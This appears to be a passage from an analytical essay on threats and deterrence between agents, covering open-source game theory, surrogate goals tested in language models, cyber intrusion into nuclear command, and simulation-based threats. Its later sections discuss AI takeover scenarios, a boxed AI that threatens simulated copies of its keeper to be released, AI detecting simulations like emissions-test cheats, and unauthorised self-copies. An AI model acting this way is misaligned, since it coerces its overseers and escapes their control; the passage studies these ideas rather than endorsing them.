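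FairBot avoids this by cooperating whenever it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and both programs cooperate.

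Mutual reading can also sustain extortion. Suppose the extortioner submits program E and the target submits program T. E leaves the target alone if the target has submitted T, and punishes it otherwise. T pays 5 if the extortioner has submitted E, and pays nothing otherwise. If the target switches to another program, it ends at −10 instead of −5. If the extortioner switches, it gets at most 0 instead of 5. Neither gains by switching, so extortion is an equilibrium, and the extortioner never has to carry out the punishment. A pair of programs that never pay and never punish is also an equilibrium.

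In the example, any payment up to 10 could be an equilibrium, not just 5, because the target would lose 10 by refusing. This is an instance of a folk theorem, a result showing that almost any outcome can be stable if it gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves. Adam Kalai and three co-authors proved one for conditional commitments in 2010. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) associates such theorems with unrestricted commitment in general. It also counts a signal of another player's intentions as a kind of commitment, because that player must stick to the decision until acting on it. Mutual reading thus lets a target show that it will refuse, but doesn't ensure that the players settle on the outcome without threats.

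Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) argue in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that players who understand each other well enough to reach an ordinary Nash equilibrium could often use the same openness to reveal commitments and reach a better outcome. With one-way reading, only the player whose mind is read can reveal commitments this way.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies cases between full openness and none. In its model, a program receives probabilities for which program it faces, instead of the other program's code. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing the probabilities the other side receives. If both players have them, the only stable outcomes without randomising are the ordinary Nash equilibria of the original game. If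 only one player has them, that player's action in a stable outcome must still be a best reply to the other's.

In the model, programs see each other only through these beliefs, so no program can reward or punish a change that the beliefs don't reveal. A real extortioner can see whether the money arrives and make the punishment depend on that, but it has to decide whether to make a threat before any money is due. If the target can switch between paying and refusing undetected, the extortioner can't reward a policy of refusal by leaving the target alone.

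Testing the target is of limited help. Duclaux and colleagues note that if one side knows the other only from its behaviour on a set of test cases, the other can behave differently in any other case without being detected. Tests can discourage this only if the side being tested can't tell them apart from the real interaction. A target that refused every staged threat might still give in when it recognised a real one, and an extortioner that suspected this would have little reason not to threaten it.

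They also simulated the prisoner's dilemma with eight programs. They measured openness as the share of a program's uncertainty about the other program's identity that its belief removed. Programs varied in how much confidence they required before cooperating. When programs required 80 per cent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at an openness of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required 50 per cent, the threshold was 0.14 or 0.07, depending on whether the beliefs reflected the programs' behaviour or their code. When programs required certainty, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared only at full openness.

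Some of these results depend on an unsettled assumption about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reach full cooperation at high openness, but there is no longer a single threshold. The simulations also don't include extortion. They show that a small increase in what players can see may change the outcome completely. The same could be true of threats, but testing this would require a game that includes them.

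### Surrogate goals

A target can also try to make threats harmless without refusing them. Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017 that an AI agent could have a surrogate goal, an additional goal that exists only to attract threats. Suppose Bob's agent negotiates for him, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business. Bob could make the agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the adverts. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, and the threat would be just as likely to succeed. If the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

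In the running extortion example, suppose the agent gives way half the time. Against the ordinary threat, Bob expects to lose 7.5, the average of the payment of 5 and the punishment of 10. If the extortioner threatens to destroy 3 of its own wealth instead, Bob expects to lose 2.5. The extortioner expects to gain 1 in both cases. With the surrogate goal, carrying out the threat no longer harms Bob, but the extortioner has as much reason to demand money as before.

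Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. In Levine's description, several people would each normally tell their agent to play a game as well as it can. A safe Pareto improvement changes the agents' options and incentives so that none of these people ends up worse off, without requiring them to predict how the agents will play. With a surrogate goal, for example, Bob doesn't have to estimate how often Alice would succeed, as he would if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone. A policy of refusing threats is not a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves an extortioner worse off and can leave the target worse off too.

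A surrogate goal deflects threats only if the threatener believes the target has it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* considers a target that only pretends to have one. If the threatener sees through the pretence, it threatens the original goal instead. A threatener may also mistake a real surrogate goal for a pretence. The target still has its original goal, so it responds to a threat against that goal as it would have without the surrogate, and is no worse off. By contrast, if the threatener can't see a policy of refusing, that policy can turn a loss of 5 into a loss of 10.

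Even a threatener that believes the agent has the surrogate goal has no reason to prefer threatening that goal, because the ordinary threat is equally likely to work. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the ordinary threat, but this would hurt him if Alice ignored the surrogate goal through incompetence.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They built 101 scenarios, each in three versions. One version contained an ordinary threat, another a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same amount, and the third a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory,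 and threatens either to spread rumours about the restaurant or to burn its own money.

They compared four methods. In the simplest, they explained surrogate goals in a prompt and told the model to adopt one. In the second, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples that paired threats to burn money with its responses to the corresponding ordinary threats. The third method split the task into three steps with separate prompts. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated it into the ordinary version, and finally responded to the translation. The final prompt included only the translated threat, so the model had no sign that the original was harmless. The fourth method used the same steps but fine-tuned the model for the translation.

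The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and measured how closely the rate at which the model gave in to the surrogate threat matched its original rate for the ordinary threat. Fine-tuning came closest, followed by the three-step method, which was slightly worse, and the simple prompt, which was much worse. This order was the same across the models tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. But GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, and with the three-step method it produced usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

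A surrogate goal also shouldn't change the agent's other behaviour, since Bob doesn't want the agent to waste his resources protecting other people's banknotes. To check this, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios, in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour where there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model |
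| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | slightly over 5 per cent |
| Fine-tuning | about 9 per cent |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | over 10 per cent |

The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more often. The three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. Based on both accuracy and side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method.

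In preliminary trials, some models were inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. Before the main experiment, the team therefore adjusted the prompts to make responses to ordinary threats more varied and to stop the models from giving in to pointless ones. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

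The scenarios were also simpler than most real threats, because each involved a single decision with two options, to give in or not. If the restaurant owner could respond to rumours with his own publicity campaign, it would be unclear what the equivalent response to burning money should be. The extortioners were only characters in a text, so the experiments didn't test whether a real one would recognise the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. The three-step method may have an advantage here, because Bob could show Alice the prompts that translate the threat more easily than he could show her what fine-tuning had done to the model. She would still need to know that the agent she was dealing with used those prompts.

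## What happens when the target can alter the threatener's mind?

A target with enough access can change the threatener so that it no longer punishes, whereas refusing threats and adopting surrogate goals both leave the threatener unchanged. In the running example, deterrence requires the chance of punishment after a transgression (*p*) to exceed the chance after compliance (*q*) by more than 4/10, and an alteration can change either chance.

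### Four kinds of alteration

The target's most direct method is to remove the threatener's disposition to punish. Kavka's defender entered a re-education programme to acquire a taste for retribution, and a target that could reverse that change would bring *p* down towards 0. The threatener would still know about the transgression and still mind it, but would do nothing. If the threatener had also tended to punish compliant targets, *q* would fall too.

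The target can lower *p* without changing the threatener's disposition to punish, by changing what the threatener believes has happened. If the target can hide seven in ten transgressions, a threatener that punishes every transgression it knows about still has a *p* of only 0.3. A clumsy attempt at deception, or a third party who wanted the two sides to fight, could raise *q* by making the threatener see transgressions that never happened.

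Changing what the threatener wants affects the payoffs that determine *p*. A threatener that no longer wants revenge will do nothing after a transgression if it is free to choose. The target could also make the threatener stop minding the transgression, so that its −6 becomes 0 and it has nothing to deter. The transgression then appears to harm nobody only because the payoffs reflect preferences that the target installed. By its old preferences, the threatener has still lost 6, though it no longer objects.

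Resetting the threatener to an earlier state removes whatever it has learned or decided since. If it committed itself on Tuesday and the target restores it to its Monday state, *p* falls because the commitment is gone. If it was already disposed to punish before then, the reset erases only its memory of the transgression, and it may still punish when it finds the damage. Resetting also lets the target erase a failed attempt at persuasion and try again. If each attempt independently works 30 per cent of the time, at least one of three will work 66 per cent of the time.

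### How reliable must the alteration be?

Suppose that the threatener would certainly punish a transgression and would never harm a compliant target, and that an alteration succeeds with probability *m*. The chance of punishment is then 1 − *m*, so the threat deters only while

10(1 − *m*) > 4, that is, while *m* < 0.6.

At *m* = 0.7, the target gains 4 by transgressing and expects to lose 3 through punishment, so it transgresses. The threatener ends at −6 if the alteration worked and −9 if it didn't, or −6.9 on average.

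The threatener could respond by threatening something worse. At *m* = 0.7, a punishment of 14 would deter the target again, but at *m* = 0.99 it would have to exceed 400. The threatener therefore has reason to make more extreme threats as the target alters its mind more reliably, until it has no punishment large enough.

The limit of 0.6 applies when the target has to transgress without knowing whether the alteration worked. If the target can first check by reading the threatener's mind, it can transgress only if the alteration seems to have worked, so even a small chance of success is useful. A check that is right 90 per cent of the time lowers the limit to 1/7, or about 14 per cent, provided that a failed attempt has no bad consequences for the target.

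A target that overestimates its ability can make both sides worse off. If the target believes *m* is 0.7 when it is 0.4, it transgresses, and its average payoff is −2 and the threatener's is −7.8. Measured rates of successful persuasion and retraining therefore matter to both sides. A later section covers these rates.

### Why secrecy matters

Suppose the threatener could settle the dispute in advance with a concession that leaves the target with 2 and the threatener with −2. As long as the threatener expects its threat to deter the target, it refuses to concede anything. But if the target has secretly tried to alter the threatener's mind, with a 0.7 chance of success, the target transgresses. On average, the target then gets 1 and the threatener gets −6.9, so both would have preferred the settlement.

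The target could reveal what it has done and ask for the concession. If the threatener can then undo the alteration, the threat works again and the target gets 0, which is less than the 1 it expects if it keeps quiet. If the threatener would undo the alteration with probability *r* and otherwise concede, the target expects 2(1 − *r*) from revealing it, which is better than secrecy only if *r* is below one half.

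The threatener may have trouble detecting the alteration on its own, because it has to examine its mind using the same judgement that the target may have changed. It could sincerely report that its threat is as firm as ever, even after the target has weakened it.

### Secret access to nuclear command systems

Nuclear strategy offers a close parallel. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) considers a state that secretly hacks into an adversary's nuclear command, control and communications. These systems include the sensors that warn of an attack, the centres from which leaders can order a launch, and the links to the forces that would carry it out. The intruder can change what the adversary believes by blinding the sensors, or prevent it from retaliating by blocking orders. The hacking doesn't change what the adversary's leaders want, so the parallel covers only some kinds of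 mental alteration.

The idea is older than modern hacking. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents that reportedly described an American programme called CANOPY WING. Its proposed methods included giving Soviet aircraft and submarines false orders in computer-simulated voices.

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that an intruder in a computer network can't reveal its advantage without losing it, which they call the cyber commitment problem. Hacking usually works only while the victim is unaware of it. Stuxnet, a computer attack on Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. By contrast, a state can parade its nuclear missiles because an enemy who knows about them still can't be sure of stopping them all.

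In a crisis, the intruder sees no need to back down. The other state still trusts its weapons, so it may escalate much further than it would if it knew they no longer worked. Its allies may also take risks because they believe those weapons protect them.

The table gives the outcomes Gartzke and Lindsay expect in such a crisis. The threatener here is the state whose weapons are supposed to deter the intruder.

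| What the threatener notices | No intrusion | Successful intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stable deterrence | War |
| An intrusion it can't repair | Intruder can bluff, or threatener strikes first | Intruder can coerce, or threatener strikes first |
| An intrusion it believes it has repaired | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

The "no intrusion" column includes false alarms, in which the threatener notices something even though there was no intrusion. If the threatener wrongly believes that its weapons are compromised, the other side can exploit that belief. Repairing the damage from a real intrusion restores the balance of power, but the threatener still knows that the other side was preparing to disarm it.

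Earlier writers mostly worried about intrusions that the victim detects, because the victim might then use its weapons before losing them. Gartzke and Lindsay consider undetected intrusions more dangerous, since a state that detects an intrusion learns it is weaker than it thought and may compromise. They expect the greatest danger between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state has the skill to disable a small arsenal and good reason to try, while the weaker one may risk war relying on weapons that won't launch.

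### What later work adds

Secretly disabling a nuclear arsenal may be harder than the argument suggests. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) writes that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate nuclear systems, but stresses that gaining remote access is difficult in practice. In *Digital Strangelove*, he accepts that a state might reasonably want the option of disabling a rival's arsenal to limit the damage if deterrence fails. He wants its leaders to weigh that benefit against the risk that having the option makes deterrence fail.

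Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a wargame to study how people might behave in such a crisis. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing an equal rival. The researchers varied whether a team could disable the rival's nuclear command system and whether the rival could disable theirs. Each capability had a high chance of success but would last for an unknown time. Most teams played two crises, the second much more severe.

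In the second crisis, 21 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons when only they had the capability, compared with 11 per cent when both sides had it. No team without the capability used them. Teams that were vulnerable and lacked the capability often said this made them more cautious, partly because they doubted their weapons would work. Only about 9 per cent of teams in the severe crisis used nuclear weapons, ten teams at most, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent may not mean much.

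The players were also very confident in hacking. In the severe crisis, 82 per cent of teams used the capability when only they had it, and 92 per cent did when both sides had it. Slightly over 30 per cent of the teams without it still wrote such an attack into their plans.

These results support the claim that secret access makes an intruder bolder. They don't test the claim that an unaware victim is the greater danger, because the researchers told the vulnerable teams about their weakness. Those teams acted cautiously, which fits Gartzke and Lindsay's suggestion that a state may compromise when it learns that it is weak. No opponent responded to the teams' plans, so the game can't show how often two such states would go to war.

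Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, criticises much of the research for relying on unfounded hypotheses about what hacking can do and how leaders would react. She argues that the structure of the network matters a great deal. An intruder can be more confident of disabling a command system that depends on a few central hubs, and has more reason to strike first. If the system has many sensors of different kinds, the intruder needs a separate way into each.

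Schneider considers attacks that exploit leaders' trust in their data the most likely to cause escalation. One possible reason follows from the deterrence condition. Blocking a threatener's orders lowers *p*, but corrupting its information can also raise *q*, which endangers even a target that has done nothing.

### How can the threatener protect itself?

The threatener can use a device that punishes automatically. Under a North Korean law from 2022, an attack that endangers the leader's command and control of the nuclear forces triggers a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets the provision as an attempt to deter strikes on the leadership by showing that such strikes would not disable the country's weapons.

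An automatic device can deter the target from altering the threatener's mind. At *m* = 0.7, the target gains 1 on average by altering the threatener and then transgressing. If a device detects the attempt with probability *d* and punishes at once, this falls to 1 − 11*d*, so a detection rate of just over 9 per cent is enough to deter the target. But the target has to know about the device. Gartzke and Lindsay recall the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter an attack because nobody has announced it.

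The device may also register an ordinary fault as tampering, leaving the target 10 worse off and the threatener 3 worse off though neither had done anything wrong. It may punish even when the threatener would rather settle. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that the automatic strike clause increases the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, sees some benefit in North Korea stating when it would strike first, because this makes its intentions clearer. But Kim thinks automation at lower levels of command could make a crisis less stable.

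A threatener can also delegate the punishment to people whose minds the target would have to alter separately. One vulnerable team in the wargame planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and to tell the other side about this arrangement. But a delegate may misjudge whether the threat's condition has been met. Analysts quoted in *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* raise this concern about Kim Jong Un delegating launch authority in a crisis.

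Suppose any one delegate can inflict the punishment, and the target has an independent 70 per cent chance of altering each delegate's mind. Each delegate also has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly believing that a compliant target has disobeyed.

| Delegates | *p* | *q* | *p* − *q* | Does the target refrain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | No |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 | Yes, barely |
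| 6 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.62 | Yes |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 | No |

A few delegates restore deterrence, but with twenty it fails again, because the target is so likely to suffer from a delegate's mistake that it may as well transgress.

Copies of the threatener held elsewhere protect it mainly against being reset or destroyed. They are less useful against persuasion or false information, because whatever alters one copy may alter every identical copy. A copy that has lost contact may also punish a target that has complied, because it doesn't know the dispute is over. Making copies beyond the target's reach can itself start a conflict. A developer would have reason to treat an unauthorised copy of an AI system as a serious loss of control, even if the system had threatened nobody.

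The threatener's remaining option is to act before the target alters its mind. Suppose that punishing the target now would prevent the transgression but leave the threatener 3 worse off. If the threatener waits and the target goes ahead with both the alteration and the transgression, the threatener ends up 6.9 worse off on average. Acting early is therefore better if the threatener thinks the chance of this is above 43 per cent. A target that expects early punishment has less reason to refrain and more reason to alter the threatener quickly, so each side's fear can increase the other's.

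Gartzke and Lindsay cite the political scientist Stephen Cimbala's warning that a state might strike first if gaps suddenly appeared in its warning system. The wargame provides little support for this, since none of the vulnerable teams without a capability of their own used nuclear weapons. But those teams had to consider nuclear retaliation, which is much worse than a loss of 3. A threatener with less to fear from acting early might do so.

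### When both sides know about the power

If both sides know that the target can always alter the threatener's mind, threats are pointless and punishment never happens. An extortioner then does best to demand nothing, so both sides stay at 0. In the deterrence example, the target transgresses and gains 4, while the threatener loses 6 and can't respond. A threatener in this position is safe only if the target has another reason to refrain, such as a law, a conscience or a need for the threatener's cooperation.

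*A Cyber-Nuclear Deterrence Game* (Soper, 2019) models a version of Chicken in which players may be able to attack each other's nuclear command systems. When only one player has a strong capability and both know it, the game is more stable because that player stands firm. When players are unsure about each other's capabilities, a one-sided advantage can make the game more or less stable, depending on their prior beliefs. When both have strong capabilities, conflict becomes more likely regardless of what they know about each other. Mutual threats between humans and AI systems need separate treatment.

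A known but imperfect power can leave both sides better off than a secret one. In the settlement example, a threatener that knows *m* is 0.7 and can't change it will concede 2 to avoid an expected loss of 6.9. But the agreement may not last. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that a state can back out of a bargain once the advantage that secured it fades, and they expect most advantages gained by hacking to fade quickly.

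A developer's power to retrain an AI system is more durable, because the developer keeps it even when the system knows about it. But the system may not know whether a particular retraining has happened, and the developer may not know how well it worked. Both sides can therefore know that the developer has this power while either is still mistaken about a particular threat.

Openly changing a threatener's beliefs can also restore deterrence. Suppose a threatener punishes every transgression but also punishes compliant targets 65 per cent of the time, because it wrongly thinks they have transgressed. The target expects −6.5 if it refrains and −6 if it transgresses, so it transgresses and the threatener ends at −9. If the target can show the threatener reliable evidence of what it has done, the rate of mistaken punishment, *q*, falls to 0 and the target refrains. Both then end at 0, and the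 target does not need to hide how it changed the threatener's mind.

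## Can simulated copies be used to make threats?

Someone who can run copies of another mind can use them to threaten it as well as to predict it. If a copy has the same memories and experiences as the original, neither can tell which of the two it is. A threatener with no power over the original can then threaten to harm any copy that disobeys, and the original has a reason to obey in case it is a copy.

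The philosopher Adam Elga described a threat of this kind in 2004. Dr. Evil is in his battlestation when he gets a message from an organisation that never lies. The organisation has built a replica of the station containing a duplicate of him, who has exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the organisation will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him. Elga concluded, a little uncomfortably, that Dr. Evil should surrender.

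Suppose Dr. Evil has the payoffs of the target in the running example and nobody can punish the original. If *c* is his probability of being a copy, transgressing is worth 4 − 10*c* to him, so he refrains when *c* is above 0.4. If there is one copy and he has no reason to think he is more likely to be one than the other, *c* is 0.5, so uncertainty about who he is deters him just as uncertainty about punishment would.

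This assumes he cares about his own experiences. If he cared only about the war outside, he would ignore the threat, because a duplicate's surrender or suffering doesn't affect the war.

### Nelson's proposal for deterring a hostile AI

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed on a mailing list that people could use simulated copies to deter an AI that had already defeated them. In his example, the world in 2040 gets either a friendly AI or a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone.

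Nelson suggests making a public promise in advance. If the AI that arrives is friendly, then in about 2050 people will ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed instead, with the same beliefs, goals and observations. They will run the copy until it thinks it is about to destroy humanity. If it goes ahead, they will shut it down before it finishes its calculation. If it relents and rewrites itself to be friendly, they will let it finish. The rogue AI of 2040 has read the internet, so it knows about the promise and can't be sure that it isn't the copy.

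The rogue AI can't escape by killing or altering the people who made the threat, because the people who would carry it out live in a history where the AI never took over. Whether the threat works also depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is to finish a calculation, both the original and the copy want to survive to do so, because a calculation done in a simulation is still real. A paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, might not count simulated paperclips and would then have nothing to lose in a simulation.

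In November 2007, Nelson widened the idea into an "Open Promise" on the blog where he later published *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). People would ask a future AI which of all the promises they could have made would have helped most, and would then keep that promise. Keeping it could use no more than about one part in 100,000 of their resources, and they would not have to do anything they considered blatantly unethical when the time came to keep it.

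Nelson thought the plan had a small but not negligible chance of working, and saw it as a last line of defence. The AI might destroy the world before it considered whether it was in a simulation, or its makers might have programmed it to assume that it wasn't. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, he adds that people never change their behaviour in response to arguments that they may be living in a simulation, and that other powerful minds may not do so either. After reading Elga's paper, he guessed that Elga himself wouldn't surrender.

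The AI must also be unable to recognise a simulation. Some carmakers' engine software detected emissions tests and restricted emissions only during them. A rogue AI that could similarly detect simulations would relent only when simulated.

### Could the AI make itself immune?

In 2010, a critic on the forum LessWrong objected that, before it first looked at the outside world, the rogue AI would alter itself so that it couldn't understand such threats. People who later ran a faithful copy would see the copy do the same, so they would have no reason to threaten it. This is a commitment race, which the AI wins by committing before it learns of the threat.

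Another contributor replied that deterrence must fail for this reason only if every AI makes itself ignore threats from everyone, including people it considers irrational, and every simulation of this kind counts as a threat. The contributor asked for a reason to believe either claim.

People might also shut down copies that had made themselves immune. Suppose the AI is certain to finish its calculation if it converts a real Earth, and 80 per cent likely to finish if it spares humanity, whether or not it is a copy. An immune AI finishes only if it is the original, which has probability 1 − *c*, so immunity is worthwhile only if *c* is below 0.2. But people would have to run and shut down copies that no threat could influence, and the AI may reasonably doubt that they would do so, since by then they would gain nothing from it.

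The objection is less persuasive for an AI that learns from human writing, since it may read about Nelson's proposal before it can alter itself. The AI could still refuse as a matter of policy after reading about it, as functional decision theory recommends for blackmail, but that policy applies only if the proposal is a threat.

### The boxed AI's threat

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong reversed the roles in a thought experiment that *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) retells as "simulation capture". You have built a superintelligent AI and trapped it in a box, where it can only compute and talk to you. It says it is simulating a million conscious copies of you, all having this conversation, and will torture every copy that refuses to let it out. If that is true, you are far more likely to be a copy than the person outside the box, so it seems you should let the AI out.

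Because you can't inspect the AI, you have little besides its word that it is running a million conscious copies of you. It has only the hardware in the box to run them on, and perhaps only your conversation to build them from. Even if it correctly predicted your next sentence, that wouldn't show that its model of you was conscious or that it was running a million of them.

You also have little reason to believe it would carry out the threat, because torturing the copies gains it nothing once you have refused. If you agree, it gets out and no longer needs to treat the copies well. In the deterrence condition, *p* may therefore be low and *q* may be high.

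Switching the AI off might not save the copies, because it could have predicted your answer and tortured them already. But if you are the kind of person who switches off any AI that makes this threat, an AI that can simulate you accurately will know that the threat is pointless. An AI that can't simulate you accurately can't have made copies that you might mistake for yourself. Your policy still wouldn't deter an AI that would threaten anybody, whatever it expected them to do. The AI could also threaten to simulate people much like you who would have let it out. They would be hostages, but you would know that you weren't one of them, because you wouldn't let it out.

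Your chance of being a copy depends on a disputed point about probability. Suppose you give the AI's story a one-in-a-million chance of being true. On one view, your chance of being a copy is no higher than that. On another, a possibility deserves more weight the more people in your position it contains. The million copies then offset the million-to-one odds, and you have about an even chance of being a copy. The second view would let an AI put more pressure on you just by claiming more copies, which is a good practical reason for a keeper not to act on that view.

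One reader proposed answering the threat with a promise. You promise that if you refuse and later build a friendly AI, you will have it use a significant fraction of a galaxy's resources to simulate you in this conversation. Every copy that refuses will get a surprise party followed by a blissful life. These copies would vastly outnumber any that could fit in the box.

The boxed AI's threat works only on someone who cares about simulated people. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't care about them, but a friendly AI would, so a hostile AI could extort concessions from it in the same way.

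### Paying copies instead of punishing them

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes rewarding the copies. In its scenario, humanity builds a safe superintelligence, spreads across much of the universe, and then runs many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to be convincing enough to fool a young AI that can take over a planet but hasn't yet built much more intelligent successors.

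When an AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators check whether it leaves people alive and free and alters its own code so that it will never harm them. It has to do this before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether its world is real. If it does, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or first tests whether it is in a simulation, it can expect at most a server to run on.

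An AI that takes over the real Earth can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. Ignoring the server, its payoffs in planets are:

| | AI is in the real world | AI is in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Spares humanity | −1 | 10 |
| Does not | 0 | 0 |

If *c* is again the probability of being in a simulation, sparing humanity is worth 10*c* − (1 − *c*). This is positive when *c* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

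This strategy can work even if the chance of building a safe AI is quite low. Suppose one civilisation in 100 manages it, and the other 99 each lose to a real hostile AI. The successful civilisation needs to run only ten simulations to raise *c* just above 1/11, and it gives up at most 100 planets. If only one in a million succeeded, that civilisation would need 100,000 simulations and might give up a million planets, which is still very little for a civilisation that owns galaxies.

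An AI that only considers the expected number of planets it gets would respond equally to one simulation with a prize of 100 planets and to ten simulations with a prize of ten planets each. Matolcsi prefers many simulations because he thinks the first AI to take over may not reason this way and may be swayed more by a high chance of being in a simulation.

Sparing humanity might also slow the AI's expansion into space. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, a much greater loss than ten planets. But three galaxies are about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so he thinks the simulators could still compensate the AI.

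The successful civilisation gives up ten planets for each AI that cooperates, and people in another world get to keep one planet. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for someone who wants to maximise total value, but he wants to do it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

### When is a reward really a threat?

Whether an AI that ignores threats should ignore these offers depends on what it would have had without them.

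| Proposal | Copy that complies | Copy that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson's | Finishes its calculation | Loses power before finishing |
| The boxed AI's | Escapes torture | Suffers torture |
| Matolcsi's | Gets ten planets | Gets at most a server to run on |

None of these copies would exist if nobody had made the proposal. Torture is worse than never existing, so the boxed AI is making a threat when it proposes to torture copies. A copy that turns down Matolcsi's offer of ten planets is no worse off than if it had never been created. Matolcsi wants every AI he creates to benefit from existing, partly for moral reasons and partly so that an AI that refuses threats has no reason to refuse his offer. By the same test, Nelson's proposal is closer to a reward than it seems when described as deterrence. In a world where the friendly AI came first, the rogue AI would never have been run without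 the proposal, so shutting it down leaves it no worse off.

A policy of refusing threats can protect an agent from being threatened. But an AI that would refuse an offer of ten planets gives people no reason to simulate it, so it gets nothing in the worlds where people win.

Nate Soares argues that some AIs would still regard the offer as a threat. Suppose an AI cares how well its copies fare on average. Without simulations, every instance that takes over a world gets a universe, but with them, most instances get ten planets or a server. The offer makes this AI worse off, and people would have no reason to make it if the AI were sure to refuse, so Soares expects it to refuse. This objection doesn't apply to an AI that cares only about the outside world, but he points out that such an AI also won't care how many of its copies are in simulations. Matolcsi replies that he is dealing with AIs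 that want paperclips, not AIs that want good experiences for their copies, and that he never threatens to destroy paperclips.

The distinction is less clear for an AI that mainly wants to survive. Matolcsi would guarantee survival to a copy that hands power to a successor aligned with humanity. A copy that merely spares people would have a 50 per cent chance of survival, and one that harms them at most 25 per cent. A reduced chance is still better than never existing, but it could look much like a punishment to an AI that thought it had just secured its own future.

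### Which AI should the simulators run?

Soares also objects that the simulators don't know which AI to simulate. An AI that took over might want paperclips, giant gold obelisks or almost anything else. Each bit of uncertainty doubles the number of equally likely possibilities, so with ten bits there are 1,024, and any particular AI can expect only one in 1,024 of the simulations to be of it. With 75 bits, the share is about one in 40 billion trillion. He concludes that an AI's chance of being in a simulation falls exponentially with the simulators' uncertainty, and that nobody would have the resources to run and reward enough simulations to make up for it.

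Matolcsi answers that the AI is just as uncertain as the simulators. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely kinds of hostile AI. Half of all civilisations lose to one of them, and the other half run two simulations each, choosing the kind at random. Among 2,048 civilisations, on average, one loses to a paperclip maximiser and the successful ones simulate two paperclip maximisers in total. A paperclip maximiser therefore has a two-in-three chance of being in a simulation, exactly as if there were only one kind of AI. Other details don't help it tell whether it is in a simulation either. If it notices that its makers have two eyes, for example, it has no reason to think this is more likely in reality than in a simulation.

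In that example, the simulators choose from the same possibilities as nature, but Soares doubts that they can. He compares them to someone trying to reconstruct a gas that began in one corner of a chamber and has since filled it. Writing down a plausible arrangement of the particles is easy, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, the simulators can invent plausible civilisations without finding the ones that physics produces. If they spread their simulations over 1,024 times as many kinds of AI as really occur, there will be only 2/1,024 simulated paperclip maximisers for each real one. The chance of being in a simulation falls from two-thirds to about 0.2 per cent, far below 1/11.

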